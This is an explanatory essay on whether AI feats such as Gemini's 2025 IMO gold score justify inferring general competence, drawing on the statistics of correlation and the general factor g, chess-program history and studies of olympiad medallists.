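# Assuming a human-like general ability factor when extrapolating from AI feats

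## Correlation, general factors and benchmarks

A general ability factor is a statistical summary of the tendency for people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. Observers of artificial intelligence often apply this pattern to machines, using a feat (a single impressive result, such as a gold-medal score at a mathematics olympiad) to guess what else an AI system can do. Few would doubt that a teenager who won that medal could also manage ordinary tasks, the intellectual work that most adults can do or learn quickly, such as filling in a form correctly or following up an email. Whether the same guess is safe for a machine depends on why it works for people, and on whether AI systems share whatever makes it work.

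The question became concrete in July 2025, when Luong and Lockhart reported that a version of Gemini, Google DeepMind's family of AI models, had scored 35 of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), enough for gold (*Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, 2025). Answering the question requires some statistics.

### Correlation across a population

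A correlation measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together across a group. The correlation between two tests is the average, across the group, of the product of each member's two standard scores. A standard score is the number of standard deviations a score lies above the group's mean (negative if below), and a standard deviation is roughly the typical distance from the mean. The correlation lies between −1 and 1. At 1, members who score higher on one test score higher on the other in exact proportion. At 0, knowing one score does not improve a straight-line prediction of the other.

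The correlation between two tests does not depend on their average scores. If everyone's vocabulary score fell by forty points, its correlation with algebra would not change. A high correlation therefore shows that people who do better than others on one test tend to do so on the other, but not how well anyone does in absolute terms.

A correlation is a property of a group, so a claim about one is incomplete unless it names the group. A single person or AI model has an algebra score and a vocabulary score but no correlation between them. The choice of group can matter a lot. If four hypothetical chatbots scored 20, 40, 60 and 80 on an algebra test and 30, 50, 70 and 90 on a vocabulary test, the correlation across the four would be 1. Adding a fifth system that can only prove theorems, with 100 in algebra and 0 in vocabulary, would change the correlation to about −0.09, even though the four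 chatbots' scores stayed the same. Mathematical and verbal ability can thus go together in people and in one collection of AI models but not in another. Applying a result from one population to another requires a separate argument.

### From a table of correlations to a general factor

Suppose a thousand people take three tests, and their scores correlate as shown in the first three columns of numbers below. All the figures are invented.

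| Test | Algebra | Geometry | Vocabulary | Loading on first component | Loading on a single common factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 1 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Geometry | 0.68 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Vocabulary | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.49 |

Those three columns form the correlation matrix, and every entry is positive. Psychologists call it a positive manifold when scores on different mental tests all correlate positively.

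The first component is the weighted sum of the standard scores that captures the most variance (variance is the square of the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread). NIST's *Principal Components*, a page in the statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the derivation, which Harold Hotelling published in 1933. Write R for the correlation matrix and v for the list of weights. The weighted sum then has variance vᵀRv, and the task is to make that as large as possible while the squares of the weights add up to 1. Without the limit, larger weights would always win. The best weights satisfy the equation

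Rv = λv

In words, multiplying the weights by the matrix gives the same weights, all scaled by one number, λ, which is the variance that the component captures. Several sets of weights satisfy the equation, and the first component uses the set with the largest λ.

For the table above, weights in the proportion 5 : 5 : 4 work. The algebra row gives 5 × 1 + 5 × 0.68 + 4 × 0.40 = 10, the geometry row also gives 10, and the vocabulary row gives 5 × 0.40 + 5 × 0.40 + 4 × 1 = 8. Each result is twice the original weight, so λ is 2. The three standardised tests each have a variance of 1, for a total of 3, so the first component captures two thirds of the variance.

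A loading measures how strongly a test is related to a factor or component. For a component, it is the correlation between the test and the component, and it equals the test's weight times the square root of λ when the weights are scaled so that their squares sum to 1. The loadings are 0.87 for algebra and geometry and 0.70 for vocabulary. The square of a loading is the share of the test's variance that the component accounts for, which is about 76% for algebra and 48% for vocabulary.

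Factor analysis instead treats each score as an unobserved common factor multiplied by the test's loading, plus a remainder peculiar to that test. If one factor is enough, the correlation between any two tests must equal the product of their loadings. The loadings in the last column of the table meet that condition, since 0.82 × 0.82 is about 0.68 and 0.82 × 0.49 is about 0.40. Vocabulary's loading drops from 0.70 to 0.49 because the first component includes some of what is peculiar to vocabulary, while the common factor excludes it. With many tests the two methods tend to agree more closely, and researchers often use the first component as an estimate of the general factor, the one dimension that summarises the positive correlations among many tests. When the test-takers are people, the general factor is called *g*. The English psychologist Charles Spearman proposed it in 1904, after noticing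 that children's marks in seemingly unrelated school subjects all correlated.

Every correlation matrix has a first component, even one in which no test correlates with any other. With three uncorrelated tests, that component has eigenvalue λ = 1 and accounts for one third of the variance. Finding a first component is therefore uninformative, but its size may be informative, as may the fact that every test loads on it positively.

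A large general factor also doesn't show what produces the correlations it summarises, which takes other evidence to establish. Spearman took his factor to reflect a mental ability used in every kind of test. Godfrey Thomson, another early psychologist of mental testing, showed that the same correlations could arise without such an ability, from many small, independent mental units, with each test drawing on some of them. The invented table fits his account too. If each test draws on 100 equally weighted units, with algebra and geometry sharing 68 of them and vocabulary sharing 40 with each, the correlations are exactly 0.68, 0.40 and 0.40, yet no unit accounts for more than a hundredth of the variance in any test.

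### Benchmarks and kinds of AI system

For AI models, the tests are benchmarks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as a standardised test, often quantitative, for comparing the performance of AI systems on a fixed set of tasks. A typical benchmark might have several hundred questions with known answers, and a model's score is the share it gets right. With scores from many models on many benchmarks, a researcher can fill in a correlation matrix as a psychologist would, with models in place of people.

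Data contamination, in which a benchmark's questions end up in a model's training data, inflates the model's score. Uncontaminated scores can also mislead. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which benchmark results often overstate how useful a system will be in practice because the tests leave out much of the complexity of real work.

Many of the best-known AI models are large language models, which developers train on text to generate, translate or summarise language. In pre-training, the model processes an enormous and varied collection of examples, typically predicting the next fragment of a text, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections in the model's network to reduce its errors. In post-training, developers refine the model, for example by rewarding outputs that people prefer or outputs that a procedure can check, such as the right answer to a mathematics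 problem or a program that passes its tests. Developers can therefore improve some skills much more than others, most easily those with checkable answers. Extra computing power at the time of use also helps, because it lets a model work through intermediate steps before it answers.

A general-purpose model is designed for many kinds of task, while a specialised system is designed for one kind. Large language models are the usual example of general-purpose models. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), an earlier publication from the same international effort, calls systems that specialise in one task or a few very similar ones "narrow AI".

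AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind used on the 2024 olympiad problems, is a specialised system. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, explained in an essay before the 2025 contest that AlphaProof solves only mathematics problems and writes only in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, handled the geometry. Together they reached the silver-medal standard, but people first had to translate the problems into formal language. The Gemini model used in 2025 read the official problem statements and wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose.

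Gemini can attempt both the olympiad and the follow-up email, so it makes sense to ask how its success at one relates to its success at the other. The question doesn't arise for AlphaProof, which cannot read or write email.

The two kinds of system overlap more than their definitions imply. AlphaProof includes a language model that its developers adapted for the purpose. Luong and Lockhart state that their team gave the olympiad version of Gemini additional training on problem-solving and theorem-proving data, access to a curated collection of good solutions, and some general hints on approaching IMO problems. That preparation made a general-purpose model somewhat more specialised, so its score is weaker evidence of what the same model could do without it.

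General-purpose models also have uneven abilities. Bengio and colleagues, drawing on evidence from before December 2025, noted that leading systems had reached gold-medal level on olympiad questions but still struggled with some tasks that look simple, such as counting the objects in an image.

### The International Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest for school students, first held in 1959. Each country may send up to six contestants. The IMO's *General Regulations* (2025) prescribe two papers on consecutive days, each with three problems and a time limit of four and a half hours. Contestants work alone with writing and drawing instruments, and may not bring books, calculators or computers. The problems should be new and come from across pre-university mathematics. Each solution earns a whole number of points from 0 to 7, so a perfect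 score is 42.

Contestants hand in a proof, a complete argument that a statement is true. Some problems ask for a particular number or formula, but Epoch AI points out that a contestant who finds the right answer without proving it gets one point at most. Many AI benchmarks, by contrast, award full marks for a correct final answer. A contestant's team leaders and a separate group of coordinators grade each script independently against an agreed marking scheme, then meet to settle the score.

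Each day's paper usually has an easy, a medium and a hard problem, in that order, though most school students could not solve even the easy one. In 2024, most contestants solved the first and fourth problems, about a third earned full marks on the second and fifth, and very few solved the third or sixth.

The Jury, made up of the national team leaders and a chair, decides the scores needed for medals each year. Under the regulations, it may give medals to at most half the contestants unless two thirds of its members agree to exceed that. Gold, silver and bronze should be in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3, so about one contestant in twelve gets gold. Everyone on the same score gets the same medal, so ties can prevent the Jury from matching these proportions exactly. *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* (Myers, 2026) tabulates the Jury's options for each year. In 2026 half the field was 333 contestants,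 and the score distribution allowed either 313 medals or 349. The Jury chose 349, awarding 55 golds, 105 silvers and 189 bronzes. Since 2015 it has debated the boundaries without seeing which scores the medal numbers correspond to, which makes it harder for leaders to vote for their own teams.

A single problem can make the difference between a gold and a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026) gives that year's boundaries as 29 points for gold, 23 for silver and 16 for bronze. One British contestant scored 7, 7, 0, 7, 7 and 1 on the six problems, for a total of 29 and a gold medal. A teammate had the same marks except for a 0 on the second problem, and took bronze with 22.

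The medal boundaries also change from year to year. According to the IMO's *Results*, gold required a perfect 42 points in 1987, 24 in 2021, 29 in 2024 and 35 in 2025. A score of 29 would have earned gold in 2024, silver in 2025 and gold again in 2026.

The moving gold boundary does little harm when judging a person, because it adjusts for how hard other contestants found the paper. That adjustment may not suit an AI system. Before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI objected that people and AI systems find problems hard for different reasons, while the gold boundary depends only on the human scores. A paper full of problems that are easy for AI systems but hard for teenagers would lower the boundary and raise the AI system's score. A gold-medal score shows where an AI system would rank among school-age mathematicians on six problems. To predict from that rank how well the system would fill in forms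 or handle email, a forecaster has to assume that the correlations found among people also hold for the system, and the marking of the six problems doesn't show that they do.

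## The inference from a single feat to general ability

The assumption that human correlations also hold for AI systems is one part of a longer argument, which people seldom write out. It has three premises:

1. People who can perform the feat can almost always do ordinary tasks.
2. Abilities go together in AI systems as they do in people.
3. Tasks stand in the same order of difficulty for AI systems as for people.

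The conclusion is that an AI system that performs the feat can do ordinary tasks, or soon will.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once directed MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, thinks people draw this conclusion without noticing. In *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, he writes that when people hear an AI system has performed some task, they credit it with the general competence they would expect of a person who did the same. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes an earlier essay in which Brooks attributes the habit to "estimators" that everyone has inherited or learned and uses to guess from one performance what else somebody can do.

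A toy model shows why the argument depends on both premises about AI. Suppose a system has a single level of ability, *a*, and can do any task of difficulty *a* or less. Using one number for ability at all tasks is an extreme version of premise 2. If the olympiad is harder than the follow-up email, as premise 3 implies, a system with enough ability for the olympiad has more than enough for the email.

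Now suppose instead that the system's ability in mathematics is unrelated to its ability with email. Its medal is then evidence only of its mathematical ability. Or suppose that a single ability governs both tasks, but email is harder for machines. A system could then have enough ability to win the medal but too little to handle the email. Even a strong correlation between performance on the two tasks would not rule this out, because correlations don't depend on absolute levels.

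There are good reasons to doubt that tasks rank in the same order of difficulty for machines as for people. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) points out that people call speech and walking easy because these come naturally to them, and call Go or the violin hard because those take talent and effort, so the labels describe difficulty for human learners. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell counts confusing human difficulty with machine difficulty among several fallacies about AI. In her account, summarised in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), this leads people to expect chess to be hard for a machine and common sense to be comparatively easy.

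*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that evolution made people very good at what their survival required, such as moving around, so these skills feel simple even where the underlying problem is not. Chess did not matter for survival, and people are bad at it. Even Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best player ever, is good only by comparison with other people. Moravec's paradox is the observation that computers struggle with what people find easiest, and find some of what people struggle with much easier. How hard a task is for people is therefore an unreliable guide to how hard it is for machines, though the order is not simply reversed, since many tasks are hard for both.

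For recent models, the philosopher Toby Ord suggests that the order in which abilities improve depends partly on what developers can check. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview, lists "assuming capabilities arrive together" among common forecasting mistakes. On his account, mathematics and coding improved quickly because a model in training could attempt a problem many times, and an automatic check rewarded the attempts that worked. An AI system would have to run 100,000 unprofitable cafés before it learned to run a profitable one this way.

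### The reverse form

If every system that can win the medal can also handle the email, then a system that cannot handle the email cannot win the medal. This is the same claim stated the other way round (its contrapositive), so anyone who accepts the three premises is committed to it. Applied to forecasting, it means that a system's ability has to pass the level needed for ordinary tasks before it reaches the level needed for the feat:

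date of ordinary competence ≤ date of the feat

A forecaster who relies on this inequality can make two opposite mistakes. They may see the feat and conclude that ordinary competence has already arrived, which overestimates the system's breadth. Or they may see a system fail at ordinary tasks, expect it to keep failing for twenty years, and conclude that the feat is at least twenty years away, which underestimates how soon feats will come. The same person could make both mistakes in turn while holding the same view of how abilities are related.

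The claim "or soon will" needs separate support. A system that has performed the feat but still fails at ordinary tasks already violates the inequality. Someone who expects it to become competent at them soon needs another reason, such as a measured trend in performance on those tasks.

In *My AI Opinions* (2026), Scott Alexander writes that AI is, in a certain sense, already smart enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs, because it can answer quantum physics problems that take a higher IQ than most such work. That comparison ranks tasks by how hard they are for humans. But Alexander doesn't conclude that AI can do the jobs. He says AI systems still get confused, make things up, act poorly on their own initiative and lack awareness of their situation, and he bases his forecast largely on a trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete. He gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do those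 jobs by 2034, which is far more cautious than the physics remark would suggest.

Silly mistakes by a new model tempt people to make the reverse inference, that the model lacks general ability. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in the *New York Times* that it failed some simple mathematics questions and couldn't count reliably. *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress*, a post from that September, objected that such failures came from examples designed to trip the model up. It also quoted the mathematician Daniel Litt, who agreed that the model can be made to answer basic questions poorly but thought that reporting those answers this way would mislead readers about its mathematical ability.

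Marcus argued that GPT-5 fell short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he described as AI as smart and flexible as any human expert. Simple errors are relevant to that claim, but they are much weaker evidence about hard mathematics. A reader who inferred from them that language models could not do hard mathematics would have been badly wrong, since OpenAI had reported gold-level olympiad proofs from another of its language models only weeks earlier.

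Some important outcomes may not require AI to be broadly capable. The scenario forecast *AI 2027* argues that language models can be on course for superintelligence without improving steadily at everything, as long as they keep improving at certain key capabilities. A participant in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a discussion of how soon very powerful AI might arrive, found this argument persuasive. If it is right, competence at ordinary tasks would be a poor early warning sign.

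### Chess

Chess is a completed test of this inference, because computers passed the best human players long ago. In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon published a paper on chess programs, including one of their own. They suggested that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have got to the heart of human intellectual activity. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon*, Simon said in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years, but it took forty.

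In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program that only played chess would ever be able to beat everyone. Programs that could beat everyone might be built, he wrote, but they would be generally intelligent and might turn down a game because they would rather discuss poetry. The psychologist Eliot Hearst had persuaded him that the best human players rely on a general ability to perceive patterns and recognise abstract concepts, and that programs without this ability would never catch up.

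Hofstadter called this speculation and said he might change his mind. He made the inference in both forms, that a champion program would have broad abilities and that a program without them would never be champion.

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, mainly by search. It generated its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own replies to those and so on, scored the resulting positions with a formula, and chose the move that led to the best outcome it could force. The magazine Distillations describes it simulating millions of possible plays every second. John McCarthy, another founder of the field, observed that chess programs depend on the game's limited "effective branching", meaning that they have a manageable number of continuations to examine at each turn. Search therefore made it possible to win at chess without the abilities that people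 use to play it.

Deep Blue could play chess but had almost no other skills, even in chess. Davis noted in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that it could not say what checkmate was, or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one (it can't, since bishops move diagonally). By 2015, Brooks wrote in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, dozens of programs that ran on a laptop had higher ratings than any human had ever achieved. They still could not explain why a move was good, beyond the fact that it left the opponent with worse options, and could teach a person only by playing against them.

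Davis, a computer scientist, was writing after Kasparov won an earlier match in 1996. He called Hofstadter's prediction "thoroughly disproved", but added that Hofstadter was right in a deeper sense, because Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game and working out where the machine was weak. Davis foresaw that a later program might take away this advantage, but argued that a reasoner who can abstract would still be vastly more adaptable than one who can't. This is a good argument for the value of abstraction, but it doesn't support Hofstadter's forecast that champion-level chess would require it.

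In February 1996, after Deep Blue had won the first game of its match against Kasparov, Hofstadter said that he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't. He said a program could bypass deep thinking, much as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings. He still placed music and literature on a higher level. In 2007 he admitted that he would not have predicted that such a "boring" kind of program would beat a champion. In *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, a profile excerpted by Longreads, he says that Deep Blue's success reveals nothing about how people play chess.

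Dropping chess from the list of activities that need general intelligence is reasonable once a computer has mastered it without general intelligence. But this leaves the inference in place for the activities still on the list, and a forecaster needs to know beforehand which feats a computer can achieve without general intelligence. Chess was an unusually good candidate. Brooks calls it a closed world, in which both players can see everything and no unknown piece appears.

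### Competence in part of a broad domain

Mathematics is a harder case than chess. It is far more varied, and the systems that reached gold level in 2025 were language models, which can at least attempt other tasks, such as writing an email. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown stressed this difference when his company announced its result, in remarks quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. He said that researchers had typically spent years on systems that mastered one narrow domain, such as Go or poker, and did little else. He described the olympiad model as a general reasoning model with new techniques for tasks whose results are hard to verify. Brown was describing his own company's unreleased system, but if he was right, Deep Blue is a poor precedent for it.

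After the 2025 results, commenters on an online forum argued about whether excellence in part of mathematics shows general competence. One thought the olympiad results were a new kind of milestone because the problems were reasonably close to the limit of human ability, came from a "somewhat general domain", and took judgement to grade, since the solutions were proofs in ordinary language. The commenter reasoned that most technical problems fit that description, so similar training methods should soon work on many of them without much larger models.

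This commenter did not claim that the models were already generally intelligent. The models still lacked continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring skills over a long period of use, and nobody knew how hard that would be to add.

A critic objected to the phrase "general domain". The critic accepted that someone who can do everything in a general domain is generally capable, at least if they haven't memorised all the answers. But someone who can do half of it may be generally competent, or may be competent in one sub-domain and incompetent in the rest, and calling the domain general doesn't settle which.

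The critic's example was self-play, in which a system improves by playing against copies of itself. Self-play produced superhuman game programs, and in a much richer form it arguably helped evolution produce human intelligence. It doesn't follow that the form used in game programs has most of the power of the form in evolution, because most members of a category are not its most powerful members.

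The first commenter agreed that olympiad mathematics uses a fairly narrow set of tools, but thought that other technical fields need larger sets, not fundamentally different ones. They accepted that crucial gaps might remain, but said this was no longer obvious. They added that a sceptic who can always suppose some unseen obstacle will never learn from evidence. Another participant doubted that olympiad problems were representative of real-world tasks, and suggested that the current type of model might never reach general intelligence, whatever its size.

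The critic was right that success in part of a domain does not establish competence in the whole. But the first commenter's claim was more modest than the one the critic attacked. It was about whether the training methods would work elsewhere, which developers can find out by trying them. The claim was also mostly about technical problems, so even if it is entirely correct, we can infer little from it about filling in forms or following up emails, where the difficulty may be keeping track of a situation over several days.

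AI has since become able to do more of mathematics, but this has not settled the dispute. In the July 2026 interview, Ord was impressed by an AI disproof of Paul Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. He said the disproof connected two areas that nobody had known to be related. But he also argued that, besides proving and disproving statements, mathematicians choose which questions are interesting and sometimes invent new branches of the subject, and he thought AI systems had not yet shown that kind of creativity.

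### A feat as partial evidence

A feat that falls well short of proving general ability may still be some evidence of wider progress, though critics dispute even this weaker claim. Mitchell, in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), revives the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's "first-step fallacy", the belief that every improvement in a program is a step along one continuum that ends in true AI. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this belief to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon.

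Of Mitchell's examples of supposed first steps toward general AI, Deep Blue and IBM's question-answering system Watson don't look like real steps in hindsight. Her third example, OpenAI's language model GPT-3, looks much more like one, given what language models have done since. Refusing to draw any conclusions from feats would have been a mistake in GPT-3's case.

Bayes's rule shows how the strong and weak claims differ. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that broadly competent AI will arrive within three years, which is odds of 1 to 4. After a feat, they should multiply those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the feat if broad competence is that close divided by its probability if not. A ratio of 100 would raise the odds to 25 to 1, or a chance of about 96%, while a ratio of 1.5 would raise the chance only to about 27%.

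Treating a feat as proof of general ability assumes that a system without general ability would almost never perform it, which makes the likelihood ratio very large. That assumption is safe for a teenager with an olympiad medal, but it was false for chess programs because fast search was enough. For a general-purpose model, the ratio is probably somewhere in between, and it depends on how much of the feat came from methods that also work on other tasks.

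How much a feat should change a forecast also depends on what the forecaster already knew. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that the 2025 results contained little news. Google had announced in May that a version of Gemini had solved a medium-hard problem from the United States olympiad, and the problems that AI systems solved in July were no harder. A forecaster who had followed the earlier results should have changed their mind very little in July, but one who had last looked at AI mathematics in 2023 should have changed it a lot.

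## What exceptional mathematical skill predicts in people

Premise 1, that people who can perform the feat can almost always do ordinary tasks, is the easiest of the three to accept. It is almost certainly true of olympiad medallists, both because human abilities correlate and because most adults can do ordinary tasks whether or not they are good at mathematics. A forecaster who explains it by the correlation alone will misjudge what carries over to machines.

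### How strongly human abilities correlate

Spearman's early data included schoolchildren's performance in classics, French, English, mathematics, music and pitch discrimination (telling one pitch from another). All fifteen correlations among these six measures were positive, ranging from 0.40 to 0.83. Mathematics correlated at 0.70 with classics, 0.64 with English and 0.45 with pitch discrimination.

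Psychologists have replicated this pattern about as often as any result in their field. When a sample of Scottish people took the Wechsler adult scale, a widely used IQ test, their arithmetic scores correlated with their scores on the other ten parts at 0.28 to 0.55, averaging about 0.41.

The pattern also appears outside the rich Western societies where psychologists usually recruit. *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations* reports results from 217 Ecuadorian adults who took 11 cognitive tests. All 55 pairwise correlations were positive and large. Factor analysis yielded a single general factor, and tests of word knowledge, such as pronouncing words, had especially high loadings on it.

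Some sets of tests give a less clean result. *Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance* (Sorjonen, Madison and Melin, 2021) reanalysed the scores of 225 Brazilian high-school students on 17 tests. The average correlation between tests was only 0.15, and the lowest was −0.47. A correlation that negative is unlikely to arise by chance among 225 people, but it could arise if a lower score is better on one of the two tests.

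Psychologists usually estimate that *g* accounts for 40 to 50% of the differences between people on a given test. That share is the square of the test's correlation with *g*, so two such tests should correlate at 0.4 to 0.5 if *g* is all they have in common. School subjects may depend on *g* somewhat more. *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics* (Niileksela, Robbins and Hajovsky, 2025) cites earlier estimates that *g* accounts for 50 to 70% of the variation in academic skills.

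If two tests have a correlation of 0.5, scores on one account for only a quarter of the variance in the other, so a person's abilities can be very uneven. Someone 4 standard deviations above the mean in mathematics would, on average, be 2 above the mean on the second test. That is still in the top 2 or 3% of the population, but only about one in a hundred such people would be as exceptional on the second test as in mathematics.

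### Whether the correlation weakens at high ability

In 1927, Spearman also suggested that abilities correlate less among more able people, which psychologists call his law of diminishing returns. If he was right, a medallist's mathematical skill predicts less about their other abilities than correlations in the whole population imply.

*Spearman's law of diminishing returns* (Blum and Holling, 2017), the largest review of the subject, combined 408 studies from a century of research and found that as ability rises, tests correlate less with each other on average and load less on *g*.

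The fall in shared variance among high scorers may be modest. Sorjonen and colleagues describe an earlier analysis of 10,535 Irish schoolchildren, in which researchers split the children into high and low scorers on one test and then calculated the first component of their scores on seven others. When they split the children by verbal reasoning, the component captured 36% of the variance among high scorers and 44% among low scorers. When they split them by numerical ability, it captured 41% and 46%, respectively.

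Other researchers doubt that the effect is real. Arden and Plomin (2007), in *Scant evidence for Spearman’s law of diminishing returns in middle childhood*, tested British twins at ages 7, 9 and 10. The first component was larger in the less able half at every age, but the difference was mostly not statistically significant. Sorjonen and colleagues suspect a statistical artefact. Some people score far below their true ability because they are ill, unmotivated or confused by the test's language. Earlier simulations showed that such disturbances can produce the predicted pattern even if abilities are no more separate at the top.

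"High ability" in this research also means a level far below that of an olympiad medallist. Niileksela and colleagues found that *g* had a stronger relative effect on mathematics among less able American schoolchildren than among average or able ones, but their able group was the top quarter. On a normal curve, about one person in 32,000 is at least 4 standard deviations above the mean. Their two samples had 8,361 children in total, so the expected number at that level was about a quarter of one child. Ordinary test data can show correlations weakening as ability rises, but not how far that trend continues.

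### Chess players

Highly skilled chess players have been easier to study because they have ratings based on tournament results. *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) combined 19 studies with 1,779 participants. Reasoning about unfamiliar problems, acquired knowledge, short-term memory and processing speed each correlated with chess skill at about 0.24, so each accounted for about 6% of the variance. When the tests were regrouped by content, numerical ability had the highest correlation, 0.35, and visuospatial ability the lowest, 0.13.

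The correlation with reasoning was 0.14 among ranked players and 0.32 among unranked ones. It was also lower among adults (0.11) than among young players (0.32). Because all the adults had rankings and most of the young players did not, these comparisons can't show whether age or skill made the difference.

The ranked players also had an unusually narrow spread of ratings, which by itself would lower the correlation. If two abilities correlate at 0.5 in the whole population, the correlation falls to about 0.19 among the top 2.3% on one of them, even though these people still average 1.2 standard deviations above the mean on the other. In Medical Xpress (2016), Burgoyne compares top chess players with the world's best basketball players, among whom height has essentially no correlation with points scored, even though height matters in basketball.

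Burgoyne suggests that top chess players, similarly, all tend to be fairly bright. In the five studies in the meta-analysis that reported a full IQ score, the average was 120.5, well above the population's 100, but scores typically varied about as much as in the population. On a normal curve, about one player in twelve would have an IQ below 100. These samples included amateurs, so that share may be lower among champions.

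Even in people, chess skill is a weak guide to other abilities, with a correlation of 0.24. Hofstadter extended this inference from chess skill to machines.

### What olympiad medallists go on to do

Judging by the main research on olympiad medallists' careers, no comparable study has given them a full set of mental tests and published the correlations. Researchers have instead followed them into adulthood. Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, traced the 4,710 people who last took part in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. About 22% earned a doctorate in mathematics, 1% gave an invited talk at the field's main international congress, and 0.2% won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

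Even among olympiad contestants, each extra point was associated with a 1 percentage point higher chance of earning a mathematics doctorate and 2.6% more publications. Gold medallists were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as people with doctorates from the ten best mathematics departments.

These outcomes are almost all mathematical, so they mainly show that skill in mathematics predicts later success in mathematics. *Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024) provides some evidence of wider ability. Among winners of 126 major scientific prizes, former IMO contestants had won 11 prizes outside mathematics, more than former physics or informatics olympiad contestants had won in any field. The same researchers followed the top 100 scorers from each of five science olympiads in 2000, and 58% had earned doctorates, compared with about 1% of the general US population.

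A doctorate is indirect evidence that someone can handle ordinary tasks, since few people finish one without filling in forms, answering email and meeting deadlines. Paid work is similar evidence, and medallists do many kinds. Of the 2,785 people who won IMO medals between 1986 and 2005, 1,080 went into academic careers. Among the others with a traceable job, more than half work with computers and nearly a quarter work in economics, business or finance. About 4% work in other fields, such as music, law and politics.

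Gaps in these records make premise 1 harder to test. About 16% of those medallists have no traceable occupation. Most of them probably have unremarkable jobs and no public profile, but a medallist who could not cope with ordinary work would be especially likely to leave no trace online. Careers also depend on opportunity. Agarwal and Gaule found that contestants from low-income countries were 16 percentage points less likely to earn a mathematics doctorate than contestants from rich countries with the same olympiad score. The lack of a doctorate is therefore weak evidence about what a medallist can do.

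### Correlation and baseline competence

A calculation can separate the two reasons why a medallist can do ordinary work, which career records can't do. Baseline competence is what nearly every adult can do, whatever their rank in ability. A medallist has it for the same reasons as everyone else, including the many people who are bad at mathematics.

Suppose that scores in mathematics and at some other task follow normal curves, with correlation ρ between them. A person whose mathematics score is *x* standard deviations above the mean will, on average, score ρ*x* on the task. People with the same mathematics score still differ at the task, with a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²). If the task needs a score above *t*, the chance that the person can do it is

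Φ((ρ*x* − *t*) / √(1 − ρ²))

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal curve that lies below *z*.

For a medallist with *x* = 4, a correlation of 0.5, and a task that needs a score above −1, the expression in brackets is (2 + 1) / 0.866, or about 3.46, and the chance of competence is about 99.97%. With a correlation of zero, the expression is 1 and the chance is still 84%, which is the share of all people who score above −1.

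The table gives the chance of competence for this medallist at easier and harder tasks.

| Score the task needs | Correlation of 0 | Correlation of 0.25 | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 97.7% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |
| −1 | 84.1% | 98.1% | 99.97% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 84.9% | 99.0% |
| +1 | 15.9% | 50.0% | 87.6% |
| +2 | 2.3% | 15.1% | 50.0% |

On easy tasks, most of a medalist's expected success comes from baseline competence. A random adult has a 97.7% chance of succeeding at a task that needs only −2, and filling in a simple form may well be that easy. Knowing about the medal can raise this estimate by at most 2.3 percentage points. For a task that needs +2, it raises the estimate from 2.3% to 50%, and all of that increase comes from the correlation.

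The correlation still matters for ordinary tasks when failures have serious consequences. At a threshold of −1, it cuts the failure rate from about one in six to about one in 3,800. Even a correlation of 0.25, close to the figure for chess, cuts it to about one in 50. Premise 1 would therefore hold even if the correlation were considerably weaker at high ability. This is because the calculation starts from a population in which most people can already do the task, which can't be assumed of AI systems.

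Some ordinary tasks may require a minimum level of ability, beyond which more ability helps little. *Understanding the functional form of the relationship between childhood cognitive ability* suggests this possibility for personal finance, where people may need enough ability to understand complex information, after which other qualities matter more. Following up an email could work the same way. A brilliant mathematician who never answers email is usually disorganised or uninterested rather than unable to write a reply.

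### What the normal curve hides

The evidence doesn't support a figure as precise as 99.97%. The formula assumes that the average score at the task rises linearly with mathematical skill, and that the spread around the line stays the same. Researchers can check both assumptions near the middle of the distribution, where most people are, but there are very few people to test at 4 standard deviations. The chance of failure there also depends heavily on the shape of the curve's far tail.

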